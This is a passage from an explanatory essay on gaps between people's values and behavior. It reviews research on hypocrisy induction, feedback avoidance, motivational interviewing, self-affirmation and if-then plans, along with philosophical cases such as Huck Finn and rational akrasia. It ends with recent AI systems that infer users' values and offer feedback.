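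The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that comfort from others prevents better behavior. Such comfort may even help people keep the value, because those who feel less uncomfortable have less need to decide that it matters less. But it probably also reduces the pressure to improve.

Seeing someone else's hypocrisy can have the opposite effect. In *Vicarious hypocrisy*, Focella, Stone and colleagues had 161 people see someone act hypocritically about using sunscreen. People became more favorable to sunscreen when the hypocrite was similar to them and from their own group than when the hypocrite came from another group. Focella and colleagues argue that people who identify strongly with a group feel implicated when a fellow member is a hypocrite, and respond by supporting the message more firmly. The two findings are compatible if a fellow member's lapse excuses people who have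 lapsed in the same way but embarrasses those who haven't.

The clearest evidence on behavior comes from a 2007 study in which Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbors'. High users cut back, but households that had used less than average increased their use. Adding a smiling face to the message for low users, to show approval, largely prevented the increase. An app that compares the parent with other parents may therefore encourage those who are doing better than average to relax. This matters because comparison with others is one of the more effective ingredients in feedback, as McLellan's students showed.

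### Avoiding the information

People can respond in these ways only if they see the feedback, and many avoid it. *'The Ostrich Problem'* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) describes a survey in which only 10% of Britons who worried about money every day checked their finances at least once a month. The review also describes a patient with diabetes who put away a blood glucose meter because using it felt like being told that they were being bad. The meter shows only a number, but patients may take a high reading as a judgment of their self-control.

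Webb and colleagues argue that when people expect bad news, their wish to think well of themselves often outweighs their wish to know and improve. In one experiment they cite, people who believed they had done badly on a set of anagrams were less likely to choose further anagrams that would reveal their ability. This is a problem for gap feedback because the people with the largest gaps have the most reason to avoid it.

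For *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?* (2017), Chang, Webb and Benn asked 288 people about a time they had ignored their progress toward a goal. One person had left credit card statements unopened while trying to pay off the debt, and another hadn't read the feedback on their university work. The strongest reasons were that the information might force them to change their beliefs or do something they didn't want to, that progress was poor, and that the goal itself made them feel bad.

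People may not know their real reasons, so a second study asked about their beliefs before offering them a chance to check their progress. Some of the same reasons predicted who would decline. So did people's sense of control over reaching the goal and their doubts about whether the information was accurate or useful. The parent might therefore be more willing to open her Sunday report if it left out work calls and showed something she could change, even if the total was just as bad.

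Avoidance also gives people an excuse. In a game that Jason Dana and colleagues introduced in 2007, a player chooses between $6 and $5 for herself without knowing which choice is worse for another player. She can find out for free, but if she doesn't, she can take the $6 and tell herself she didn't know it would hurt anyone. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice* (2023), pooled 33,603 decisions in games of this kind. About 40% of people avoided the information when they had the choice, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

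That comparison favors feedback people don't have to ask for. But people can switch off an app more easily than leave an experiment, and Vu argues that moralistic messages encourage avoidance by threatening people's self-image. She suggests trying less moral emphasis but notes that researchers still need to test this properly.

Sometimes avoiding the information is sensible. Webb and colleagues cite research in which beginners preferred to hear about what was going well because it kept them motivated. Someone in her first week of leaving her phone in a drawer might do better without a detailed account of the day she took it out.

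### Letting people describe the gap themselves

Addiction counselors have long seen clients explain away their behavior. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing in the 1980s and early 1990s in response to that problem. The counselor asks clients what matters to them and how things are going, then repeats back what they say. This lets clients notice the gap and make the case for change themselves, without the counselor telling them that they are falling short.

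Suppose the parent sees such a counselor, who asks what a good evening at home looks like. She says she would read to the children and hear about their day. The counselor asks how last night went, and she admits she was on her phone by seven. "So you want to hear about their day," the counselor says, "and by seven your attention is somewhere else." "I hate that," she replies. "I could leave my phone in the kitchen until they're asleep." The counselor asks how that might work, instead of praising the idea or suggesting others.

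If the counselor had opened with "Three hours a night is a lot when you have young children," the parent would probably have defended her phone use by mentioning her job. Hearing herself make that argument might have made her more attached to the phone. The main idea behind the method is that people persuade themselves by what they say aloud, as they may also do in hypocrisy induction, so the counselor tries to have them argue for change.

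In a small experiment published in 1993, Miller and colleagues assessed 42 problem drinkers and had therapists give them feedback on the results in either a confrontational or a sympathetic style. Confrontation produced more arguing and denial, and the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. That link doesn't prove that confrontation caused the later drinking, because therapists may have confronted clients more when those clients were resisting. The two styles also didn't differ significantly in their overall effect on drinking.

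Reviews of the full method find modest benefits. A 2023 analysis by Rabea Schwenker and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, covered 93 trials and 22,776 people with alcohol or drug problems. Compared with no treatment, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation immediately afterward, 0.20 standard deviations a few months later, and 0.12 after that. It did about as well as other active treatments. The reviewers had little confidence in most of these estimates because many trials had weaknesses.

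In some trials, the control group received an assessment and feedback without motivational interviewing. Motivational interviewing did no better than this in the first months, but was ahead by about 0.24 at later follow-ups. How someone discusses a gap may therefore add to the effect of the information itself, though only a few trials made this comparison.

Outside addiction, the evidence is thinner. In 2018, Helen Frost and colleagues examined 104 earlier reviews on health and social care. Only 11 of the 155 pooled comparisons provided evidence of at least moderate quality that the method worked. Most of those 11 concerned drinking, drug use or exercise, and most showed effects for less than six months. The method also takes a trained person's time, which is one reason for the interest in counseling chatbots.

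### Affirming something else first

Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable overall. If so, they should be able to face a failure in one part of life when they feel secure about another. Self-affirmation exercises are based on this idea. People typically spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them before they receive unwelcome information.

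Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled tests of self-affirmation with health messages in 2015. People who had affirmed a value accepted the messages slightly more (*d* = 0.17), formed slightly stronger intentions (0.14), and changed their behavior more (0.32). Usually intentions change more than behavior. The behavior estimate rests on the fewest participants per study, so publication bias may have inflated it. Leach and Iyer (2023), in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, report an unpublished synthesis of experiments which found that affirmation also makes people more open to moral criticism of groups they belong to.

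But affirmation can also remove the discomfort that was supposed to make people change. Yousaf and Gobet, in *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, had people advocate religious practices that they hadn't recently kept up to their own satisfaction. The participants felt more guilt and shame than a control group, and a religious self-affirmation task eliminated both. If the guilt would have led them to practice more, the affirmation may have made that less likely.

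Which effect is stronger may depend on timing. In 2010, Clayton Critcher and colleagues found in experiments that affirmation reduced defensiveness only if it came before people began defending themselves. The choice of value probably matters too. Writing about being a loyal friend could reassure the parent before she sees her chart, but writing about being present for her children would be closer to the first step of hypocrisy induction and would make the chart more uncomfortable.

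People who affirm a value don't necessarily become complacent. In *Helping the self help others*, a study of about 50 people, those who had affirmed a value set aside a larger share of income for charity in a spending survey than a control group did. The study is too small to rely on, and people can say in a survey that they would give more than they actually would.

### Turning discomfort into a plan

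Even when someone accepts the feedback, the motivation to act on it may fade quickly. Hallsworth describes an experiment in Vietnam in which children watched a video about eating too much sugar and recorded a summary for other schools. They were then less likely to choose sweetened milk than children who had watched a video about transport. When other children spent 15 minutes filling in a questionnaire before choosing, more of them took the sweetened milk. Hallsworth concludes that induced hypocrisy creates a brief opportunity to use other techniques.

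The best-studied technique is an if-then plan, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced in the 1990s as an "implementation intention." The parent decides, "If I hang up my coat after work, then I'll put my phone in the kitchen drawer," rather than just resolving to use her phone less. Because she chose the moment in advance, hanging up the coat should bring the drawer to mind, and she doesn't have to remember the goal or reconsider it when she is tired.

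Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an effect of *d* = 0.65 on goal achievement. In a later review of 642 tests, they and Olivia Listrom found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had a real if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were already motivated. Since a plan does little for someone who doesn't want to change, it might work well alongside gap feedback, which can motivate people but often fails to get them to act.

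Results outside the laboratory are weaker. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues had several hundred gym members plan the days and times they would exercise over two weeks, and found that the plans made no difference to their visits. This wasn't a full test of if-then plans, because the members wrote a schedule instead of linking each visit to a cue, but many apps would offer something equally simple.

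Leach and Iyer describe a related exercise, mental contrasting, in which people picture the future they want and then the obstacle in their way. According to Gabriele Oettingen, who developed it, pleasant thoughts about the future can reduce motivation by making the goal feel already achieved. Thinking of the obstacle corrects this and shows people what the "if" in their plan should be. For the parent, the obstacle might be the message from her manager just after dinner. Guoxia Wang and colleagues pooled 21 studies of the two exercises used together in 2021 and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation.

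A plan also makes some defensive responses harder. In Stone's experiment, people chose the direct remedy when someone put condoms in front of them. Similarly, a parent who has a drawer she can use tonight has less reason to buy the children a present instead.

### Discovering a gap and being accused of one

Hallsworth advises having people advocate their values publicly but discussing their lapses privately and supportively, so they can change without losing face. Stating a value publicly makes it harder to abandon, but people whose failures become public risk losing status, so they defend themselves. He cites an Australian study in which a hypocrisy message about using a phone while driving worked better online than face to face, perhaps because nobody was there to judge.

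Fried's results and the experiment with problem drinkers point the same way, though neither is strong evidence. An accusation also gives people something to argue about besides the behavior. If the parent's husband tells her she is always on her phone, she can reply that he is no better or that he is still angry about the weekend, but neither reply would apply to a chart.

Publicity can also help. In the experiments that Harkin and colleagues reviewed, monitoring worked better when people reported their results to someone or made them public, and the basketball referees seem to have changed after newspapers covered their bias. People in the monitoring programs were reporting progress toward a goal, which differs from having someone expose a contradiction. The coverage of referees concerned the whole profession, so no individual had to defend his own record.

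Hallsworth explains the difference by saying that induced hypocrisy works when people feel guilt and backfires when they feel shame. The distinction is less clear in the evidence, since Yousaf and Gobet's participants felt more of both. Leach and Iyer present a different account, which Nicolas Gausel and Leach proposed in 2011. In this account, people become defensive when they feel rejected because others condemn them, or inferior because they think the failure reveals a defect in their whole character. Shame about a specific fault can instead lead people to improve.

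The two accounts lead to partly different advice. On Hallsworth's account, an app should avoid anything that might cause shame. On Gausel and Leach's, it could cause some shame, provided the message kept to the particular fault. "You were on your phone during dinner on four nights" describes a specific fault that the parent could correct on the fifth, while "You aren't the mother you say you are" condemns her whole character. Both accounts would rule out the second message. Choosing between the accounts would require an experiment comparing kinds of shame.

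Leach and Iyer cite research by Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues, who found that people underestimate how much others want constructive feedback, even when it is critical. Potential critics keep quiet because they worry about damaging the relationship. So a private remark from someone the parent trusts may be better received than that person fears, particularly if it suggests something she could do.

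Hallsworth worries that public accusations of hypocrisy can also stop people from speaking up about climate change. Critics attack campaigners for taking a flight or buying imported fruit, and people who fear such attacks may go quiet. Going quiet protects them from the charge of hypocrisy but doesn't make them fly less. Hallsworth suggests that campaigners admit their inconsistencies before critics point them out, with real regret and an intention to do better. Listeners think less of them than if they had no faults to admit, but judge them less harshly than people whose hypocrisy comes out later.

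## Is acting consistently the same as acting better?

Bringing someone's behavior into line with a value improves that behavior only if the value is good and nothing more important is at stake. An if-then plan would help a gang member remember to threaten a witness just as well as it helps the parent remember to put her phone in the drawer.

### Three standards for "better"

Suppose the parent's evening phone use falls from three hours to one. Her behavior is now closer to her stated value, but it may not be closer to what she would endorse after informed reflection. She might decide that she took her idea of a good evening from her own mother, who had no job, and that it doesn't suit her family. She also may not be acting morally better. If she cut her phone use by no longer calling her sick sister, she may be acting worse.

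*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) draws similar distinctions with the example of Flora, who is ordering lunch. Flora might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and order the roast beef anyway, which is a value-behavior gap. She might choose the local beef because she wrongly believes it has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or she might come to think that she has always given animals too little weight. Comparing her order with her stated values would reveal only the first problem. She needs better information to correct the second and a better value to correct the third.

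Judging whether conduct is morally better also requires a moral view, and people disagree about morality. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) says that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and that he can't prove his own is better. The experiments on gap feedback avoid this problem by measuring whether people moved toward a value that the researchers already considered good.

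### When closing the gap makes things worse

| | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Good value | No gap | Gap: changing the conduct is an improvement |
| Bad value | Gap: changing the conduct makes things worse, and changing the value is an improvement | No gap |

The swimmers who favored saving water but let the shower run had a good value and fell short of it. Bennett's example of someone with a bad value and good conduct is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up in rural Missouri and has never heard anyone question slavery, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done Huck no harm.

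As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck realizes that he is helping Jim escape slavery. He feels so miserable about it that he sets off in a canoe to report him, and Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth, and he concludes that he is weak and wicked.

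Huck's experience is much like gap feedback. He saw that his conduct conflicted with a value he sincerely held, felt uncomfortable and resolved to do better. If he had kept that resolution, Jim would have gone back to slavery.

Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, as an example of a man who lived up to bad principles. Bennett argues that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it because he thought mass murder was his duty. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this inner conflict. His conduct matched his stated values, so there was no gap for feedback to correct. His case also shows that people can feel terrible *because* they are doing what they believe is right, so they can't tell from their discomfort whether to change their conduct or their principles.

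(The table is a simplification. A gang member who betrays his friends to keep their money falls short of a bad code without behaving well.)

Bennett advises checking principles against sympathies. He mentions the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. But sympathy can also be mistaken, as when a mother can't bear to hand her screaming child to the doctor. Huck never considered revising his principles. He worked out that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, so he gave up on morality.

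### Can it be rational to act against your own judgment?

Nomy Arpaly rejects the usual philosophical view that akrasia, acting against one's best judgment, is clearly irrational. In *Moral Worth* (2002), she uses the term "inverse akrasia" for cases where the act is right, such as Huck Finn's failure to turn Jim in. Bennett thinks Huck acted on feeling alone, without any reason. Arpaly suggests that during his time with Jim, Huck kept noticing that Jim was a person like himself, although he never put this into words. If that is why he couldn't turn Jim in, he acted for the reason that made his act right, and he deserves credit.

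According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Arpaly made a related argument in 2000 about Emily, a student who has always believed she should get a PhD in chemistry. Her talents don't suit the field, but whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her growing sadness and restlessness and decides to continue. Arpaly thinks Emily would be acting rationally if she quit on impulse one day, even while still believing she ought to stay. In Arpaly's view, a best judgment "is just another belief," and quitting would conflict with that belief but fit most of Emily's other beliefs and desires.

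Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly, even if things turn out well, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides have a point, since Emily made a good choice but in a way that would often lead her to bad ones.

Arpaly's claim is also hard to use as advice. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) explains that nobody can follow the instruction "go against your better judgment," even when doing so would be the most rational course. But someone else can apply the claim. A supervisor who notices Emily keeps missing lab sessions could ask whether she still wants the degree, instead of telling her she is falling short of her goal.

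Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, denies that akrasia itself can be rational but argues that people can reason their way out of it in either direction. His argument turns on two ways of stating what rationality requires:

- Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires that you intend to do it.
- Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

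On the narrow version, Emily's only option is to commit herself to the degree. On the wide version, rationality rules out only the combination of judging that she ought to stay and not intending to. She can resolve that by forming the intention or by giving up the judgment.

For Hinchman, abandoning a judgment counts as reasoning only when a person has reasonable grounds to distrust it, not when she has merely forgotten it, become confused or rebelled against it. Emily's years of unhappiness give her such grounds. If the parent sees a bad chart and decides a minute later that hours don't matter, her grounds look weaker, though she could still be right.

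### Do people usually fall short of good values?

Arpaly doubts that Huck is a rare case and that most people's values are better than their behavior. She thinks that people with terrible opinions who treat others decently are as common as people with fine convictions who behave badly, though she offers no data. One of her examples is a student who preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates.

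Some evidence supports the reply. In 2001 Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in dozens of countries tend to rank benevolence among their most important values and power among the least. But a person can value benevolence and apply it only to a narrow circle of people. Huck's neighbors probably thought of themselves as kind, though many owned slaves.

The experiments can't show how common good values are, because researchers chose which behaviors to study. They mostly chose things like saving water, using condoms, recycling and not discriminating, which few people in their samples would have opposed. So almost all of these studies cover cases where changing the behavior is an improvement.

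The exceptions are less reassuring. Yousaf and Gobet made people feel guilty about neglecting religious practices, but whether those people ought to practice more depends on religious questions that no experiment can answer. Waddell tried to get Black students to care less about peace. The methods require only a value that the person holds or that the researcher can persuade them to adopt, even if it isn't a good one.

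The problem is worse if Mauduy and colleagues are right that hypocrisy induction works by showing people they have departed from a social norm. Feedback would then push people toward whatever those around them approve of. That is fine for littering, but in Missouri it would have pushed Huck to return Jim to Miss Watson. The reply is probably correct for everyday behavior like wasting water, but it is much weaker for values that a whole community might be wrong about.

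### Gaps that aren't failures

Even when the value is good, a gap may not be a fault. The most common reason is probably that values compete for the same time and money. Suppose the parent has three hours between dinner and bed. She thinks she owes her children two hours, her job an hour and a half, and her sister half an hour. That adds up to four hours, so she will fall short by at least an hour however she spends the evening. An app that tracks only her time with the children could show that she has closed the gap when she has just taken the time from her sister.

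O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which Flora's grandmother has lovingly prepared grilled chicken. Eating it would be considerate to her grandmother but might go against Flora's concern for animals.

Some values are ideals that nobody fully meets. A father who wants to be patient with his children every day will fall short most weeks. The ideal can still help him if it makes him more patient than he would otherwise be, so feedback on whether he is improving is more useful than feedback on how far he is from perfection.

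Other people lack the means to do what they value. A tenant who wants to save energy may live in a badly insulated house that only the landlord can change. Feedback can make her feel guilty. Giving the feedback to the landlord would do more good.

Finally, people may state a value for show. Someone who doesn't recycle, and only pretends to her colleagues that she cares about it, has no real conflict between her values and her behavior. Pressing her to recycle could still help the environment, but it would bring her behavior closer only to her stated value, not to anything she would endorse on reflection.

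### Consistency as a way to learn

Feedback can also improve people's values if it points out an inconsistency between two of their moral judgments. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this process consistency reasoning. As Rehren and Blunden (2024) explain in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a person notices that she judges two cases differently although she sees no morally relevant difference between them. She can accept the inconsistency, which means giving up any claim to a good reason for either judgment, or she can revise the judgment that seems less defensible.

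Huck Finn could have asked himself why it would be wrong to own him but right to own Jim. He would have struggled to name a difference between them that mattered. Bruneau's exercise on blaming Muslims for extremist attacks used the same kind of comparison.

But someone who has judged like cases differently can become consistent by changing either judgment. In Bruneau's cases, they could do so by blaming all white people for what Dylann Roof did. Kumar and Campbell accept that consistency reasoning doesn't always lead to improvement, but they argue that it tends to make people more inclusive when they can reason together and have accurate beliefs about others, such as how much harm a group suffers.

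Rehren and Blunden think the evidence for this is poor. They found that Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers to show that consistency reasoning changes people's minds. All three study how the order in which people judge moral dilemmas affects their answers. In one, participants rated two acts: pushing a person to his death to save five others, and flipping a switch that saves five but kills one as a side effect. Their ratings of the two acts were closer when they judged the pushing first. Kumar and Campbell think these people saw no relevant difference between the acts and adjusted their second answer to match the first. But psychologists have proposed other explanations, and people may not reason about slavery or prejudice as they do about these dilemmas.

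Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress across whole societies. Such progress is much harder to demonstrate than a change in individuals. For individuals, Bruneau's results and the drop in meat purchases among Schwitzgebel's students are better evidence than the trolley studies, though neither proves that noticing an inconsistency caused the change.

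People may also need help noticing their own inconsistencies. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two preregistered experiments with representative British samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. So a friend could help by pointing out two cases the person seems to have judged inconsistently, as long as the friend lets the person decide whether the cases are really alike.

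### What observers think of people who know they are doing wrong

Most people don't seem to see consistency as a virtue in someone who behaves badly. Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, asked Americans to judge people who did things like speed, litter or gossip. (This is Stephanie Schwartz, not the values researcher Shalom Schwartz.) Some participants read only that "Sam often speeds while driving." Others also read whether Sam believed speeding was wrong.

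In all three studies, with 302, 391 and 1,092 participants, people rated Sam's moral character higher if he believed he was doing wrong, and lower if he didn't. The effects were small. In the largest study, each belief changed ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with when people knew nothing about his beliefs. People also judged the act itself slightly more wrong (by 0.16 points) when Sam thought it was wrong, perhaps because they think people shouldn't violate their own standards. But they didn't judge it more leniently when he saw nothing wrong with speeding than when they knew nothing about his beliefs.

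Schwartz and Inbar propose that observers assume someone who disapproves of his own behavior wishes he didn't do it. Participants' ratings of what Sam really wanted statistically accounted for the differences in how they judged his character. That assumption is generous, since Sam speeds often and could presumably slow down.

People judge a wrongdoer much more harshly if he also condemns others. Schwartz and Inbar cite a 2017 study by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, who found that people particularly dislike someone who publicly condemns what he does in private, because the condemnation falsely implies that he doesn't do it. People who condemned a behavior but admitted doing it themselves were judged about as favorably as people who did it and took no public position.

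These are opinions about fictional people, so they can't show who is morally better. But the philosopher Alison McIntyre reached a similar conclusion by argument in 2006. She pointed out that if akrasia is always irrational, people who break a resolution can avoid the charge of irrationality by persuading themselves that the resolution was a mistake. She thinks it is usually more rational to admit that you still believe in it. On her view, a parent who looks at her chart and says "I should have put the phone away" has done better than one who talks herself into believing the evening was fine, even if both spend the next evening on their phones.

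## Can AI systems find these gaps and help people close them?

AI systems can now infer a good deal about what people care about from their screens, chats and conversations. There is much less evidence that telling people about these inferences changes what they do. In most of the recent studies, researchers measured whether people recognized themselves in the AI's description or liked using the system. In a few, they asked people what they had done. None of the studies showed that anyone behaved more morally.

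### The steps from a record to a message

Suppose an AI advisor replaces the parent's Sunday chart. To tell her something true and useful, it has to complete five steps:

1. Learn the value. She can say that evenings with her children matter to her, or the system can infer this from what she writes and does.
2. Record the conduct. Her phone logs when the screen was on, but not whether the children were at their grandmother's that night.
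3. Infer what the conduct means. An hour in a messaging app could be gossip, work or a conversation with her sick sister.
4. Compare the two. Someone or something has to decide how much of an evening her value requires, given everything else she cares about.
5. Tell her, at a moment and in words that make a change more likely than an excuse.

Ordinary screen-time apps handle the second step and a crude version of the fourth, in which the user sets a limit in minutes. Language models help most with the first and third steps because they can interpret text and images that nobody has categorized. But mistakes in the early steps carry through to the feedback. If the system has mistaken the sister's messages for gossip, tactful wording only makes the user more likely to accept the wrong feedback.

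### From screenshots to life goals

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a program that tries to work out people's long-term goals from how they use their computers. Users first answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities, but not about their goals. Tempo then takes screenshots as they work, and a language model builds up an interpretation in four levels.

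| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | What happens on the screen | Searching for "Gareth Bale retirement" |
| Action | Several operations with one purpose | Following up a chat about football by reading about Bale's career |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Managing homesickness through music, food and news |
| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind several activities | Keeping up family and cultural ties while living abroad |

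Only the lowest level is a plain description. Each higher level is an inference about purpose, and the inferences become harder because the same act can serve many goals. Sapkota and colleagues give the example of someone who compares living costs in another city and looks up its schools. This person may want cheaper rent, a stable home for a growing family, or a way out of a community where they no longer feel they belong. More screenshots wouldn't necessarily show which, since people with any of these goals might open the same spreadsheet.

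Tempo therefore lets users correct it. They can reword a striving, merge two of them, move an activity from one to another, or delete anything that is wrong, and the program has to preserve those edits. Tempo once classified the first author's messages about ethics approval and paper logistics as an effort to build a professional reputation. The author was just doing administrative work, so they removed the activity, and Tempo reassigned the messages to research.

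Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings it had inferred. On a scale from -3 to +3, the average rating for accuracy was 1.25, and 80% of the strivings scored at least 1. One participant was astonished that the program had identified what they considered a purpose in life.

These ratings are encouraging but hard to interpret, because two simpler versions of the program did almost as well, with 79% of strivings scoring at least 1 for accuracy. One version left out the users' answers to the twelve questions, and the other left out both those answers and the intermediate levels. However, including the answers brought individual strivings closer to users' priorities, and including the levels made the whole set more representative of what users were working toward.

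People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge this risk and saw several participants accept a flattering striving without checking the evidence for it. The study didn't mix in strivings inferred from somebody else's screen, which would have shown whether people rated those lower.

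The records were also limited, with the median participant supplying 1,498 usable screenshots, which the researchers equate to about three hours of active screen time. Some participants changed their behavior because they knew the program was recording them. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. These changes made the records less typical of them, though they may have helped their work.

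Tempo's method also limits its ability to find value-behavior gaps. It infers what people are striving for largely from what they do, so the more someone neglects a goal, the less evidence of it there is, and a completely neglected goal may leave no trace. Tempo can detect such a goal only if users mention it in their answers or add it when they edit. Tempo also records only what happens on screen. Participants said that relationships and health were central to their goals, but little of either appeared in the data. If the parent put her devices away at six and played with her children until bedtime, Tempo would have no record of it.

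The researchers did build a prototype coach that performs the last two steps. It looks for strivings that are gaining or losing momentum, then opens a conversation in the style of motivational interviewing. Before a deadline, it pointed out to the first author that research was taking time from close relationships, and suggested a 15-minute call home before the author's usual late-night food order. The coach thus combined gap feedback with something close to an if-then plan. But the researchers demonstrate it only with this author, who helped design it, and they don't report whether the call took place.

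### What a month of chatting reveals

Chats are another source of evidence about values, and they cover parts of life that never appear on a work computer. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well an AI could infer people's values from their chats. Twenty people in their twenties messaged a chatbot called Day for about 24 days on average. They talked about whatever they liked, and nobody had instructed Day to ask about values.

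A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-question survey of values, and explained each prediction. The participants examined the predictions and explanations in a long interview. Afterward, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI systems can understand human values.

That figure measures how convincing the system was. To measure its accuracy, the researchers compared its predictions with people's own survey answers on a six-point scale. The two matched exactly 30% of the time and were within one point of each other 64% of the time. The 64% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

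Weighted kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Across the 19 values in the survey, it averages about 0.25. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within a point 75% of the time, but kappa was 0.01. This is presumably because most people rate that value highly, so a high guess is usually close. When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers.

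Some of the errors were systematic. The model overestimated how much people cared about directing their own lives and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. When a subject had never come up, it assumed the person cared little about it. For example, one man rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model predicted 2. It also relied too much on small details, citing one man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. It confused being hard on oneself with worrying about what others think.

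The most revealing cases for gap feedback are two people who had rated caring for nature highly but for whom the model predicted a score of 2. One was a man who had talked about meditation and was surprised that the model hadn't connected it with nature, so the model had missed a value he held. The other was a woman who thought the low score was fair because she cared about nature but did little to help it, so her score reflected a gap between her values and her behavior. Other mismatches arose because people had misread a survey question.

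The numbers look the same in all these cases, so a system that reports every mismatch as a gap will sometimes present its own errors as people's failures. Asking the user helps only partly, because an objection can be a correction or an excuse. If the parent relabels an hour of scrolling as "recovering from work," an editable system like Tempo has to accept the new label in either case.

### Have these systems changed what people do?

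Designers have helped people examine their lives more often than they have helped them act on what they see. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) examined 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and found that only 12 helped users reflect beyond describing their experience, while 74 supported only momentary use. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

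A few systems from 2026 aim to go further. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict lapses. Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days. A language model turned the conversations into rules about how each person behaves, for example that someone deflects when an authority figure challenges them but not when a peer does. It then used the rules to predict what the person would do next in a conversation, such as agree, deflect or ask a question.

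Another language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 for how well they matched what the person went on to say. The average was 0.60 with the person's own rules, and 0.46 with either another participant's rules or no personal history. This shows that the rules captured something specific to each person. The Tempo study lacked this kind of check.

Participants marked 114 of these patterns as behavior they wanted to change, such as gaming when work was due. One person wanted to be patient when their mother repeated herself, but kept asking her why she did it. Predictions for the marked patterns scored 0.86, counting only moments when the system had judged that one of the patterns applied.

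The researchers didn't use the predictions to intervene. They interviewed seven participants again a few months later, and some said just seeing the patterns had helped them begin to change. One thought a private nudge from a watch would feel less judgmental than a correction from another person. These reports come from a few volunteers with no comparison group, so they are a reason to run a trial but not evidence that the method works.

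*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps students set goals and reflect on their values. The chatbot includes a dartboard-style chart of how closely students' actions match their values in different parts of life, based on what they report about themselves. Thirty undergraduates used it for a week. They rated the chart's usefulness at 3.47 out of 5, lower than simple progress tracking (3.80), though one student said the chart had helped with adjusting priorities. The researchers measured usability and self-reported well-being. Well-being improved modestly, but there was no control group, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot caused the improvement.

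In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 students as they tried an AI companion that discusses sleep and step counts. The companion is meant to get users to ask "Why might this have happened?" instead of "Did I fail?", and it suggests causes such as the weather or a busy schedule. Students said this made them more curious and less hard on themselves. But the data were made up, so the study couldn't show whether students would learn anything about their own lives. The approach could also backfire with moral lapses, since people who justified their behavior in the earlier hypocrisy experiment didn't become more willing to help.

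Only one of these systems was tested for its effect on what people did. In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people with recurring regrets and had them record voice journals for 15 days. Every five days, participants imagined how events could have gone differently and wrote if-then plans. Half received detailed prompts based on a theory of emotion regulation, and the other half received one minimal prompt. Those with detailed prompts reported carrying out about one more plan every five days than the others.

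They also wrote nearly twice as many plans (6.5 per session, compared with 3.3), so they had more to carry out. Both groups became better at adapting how they coped with problems, but there was no untreated group for comparison. AI seems to have played only a small part, mainly transcribing the journals, so any benefit probably came from the questions and the planning.

| System or study | Participants | What the researchers measured |
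|---|---|---|
| Tempo (Sapkota and colleagues) | 14, for a week | Insight: whether people recognized their goals |
| Values from chats (Yun and colleagues) | 20, for about a month | Insight: accuracy of predicted values and reactions to them |
| Predicted speech (Samaradivakara and colleagues) | 14, for 7–10 days | Accuracy of predictions, then insight in interviews |
| GROW (Shah and colleagues) | 30, for a week | Usability and self-reported well-being |
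| KRIYA (Zhu and colleagues) | 18, in one interview each | Reactions to made-up data |
| Guided journals (Kim and colleagues) | 20, for 15 days | Conduct, as people reported it |

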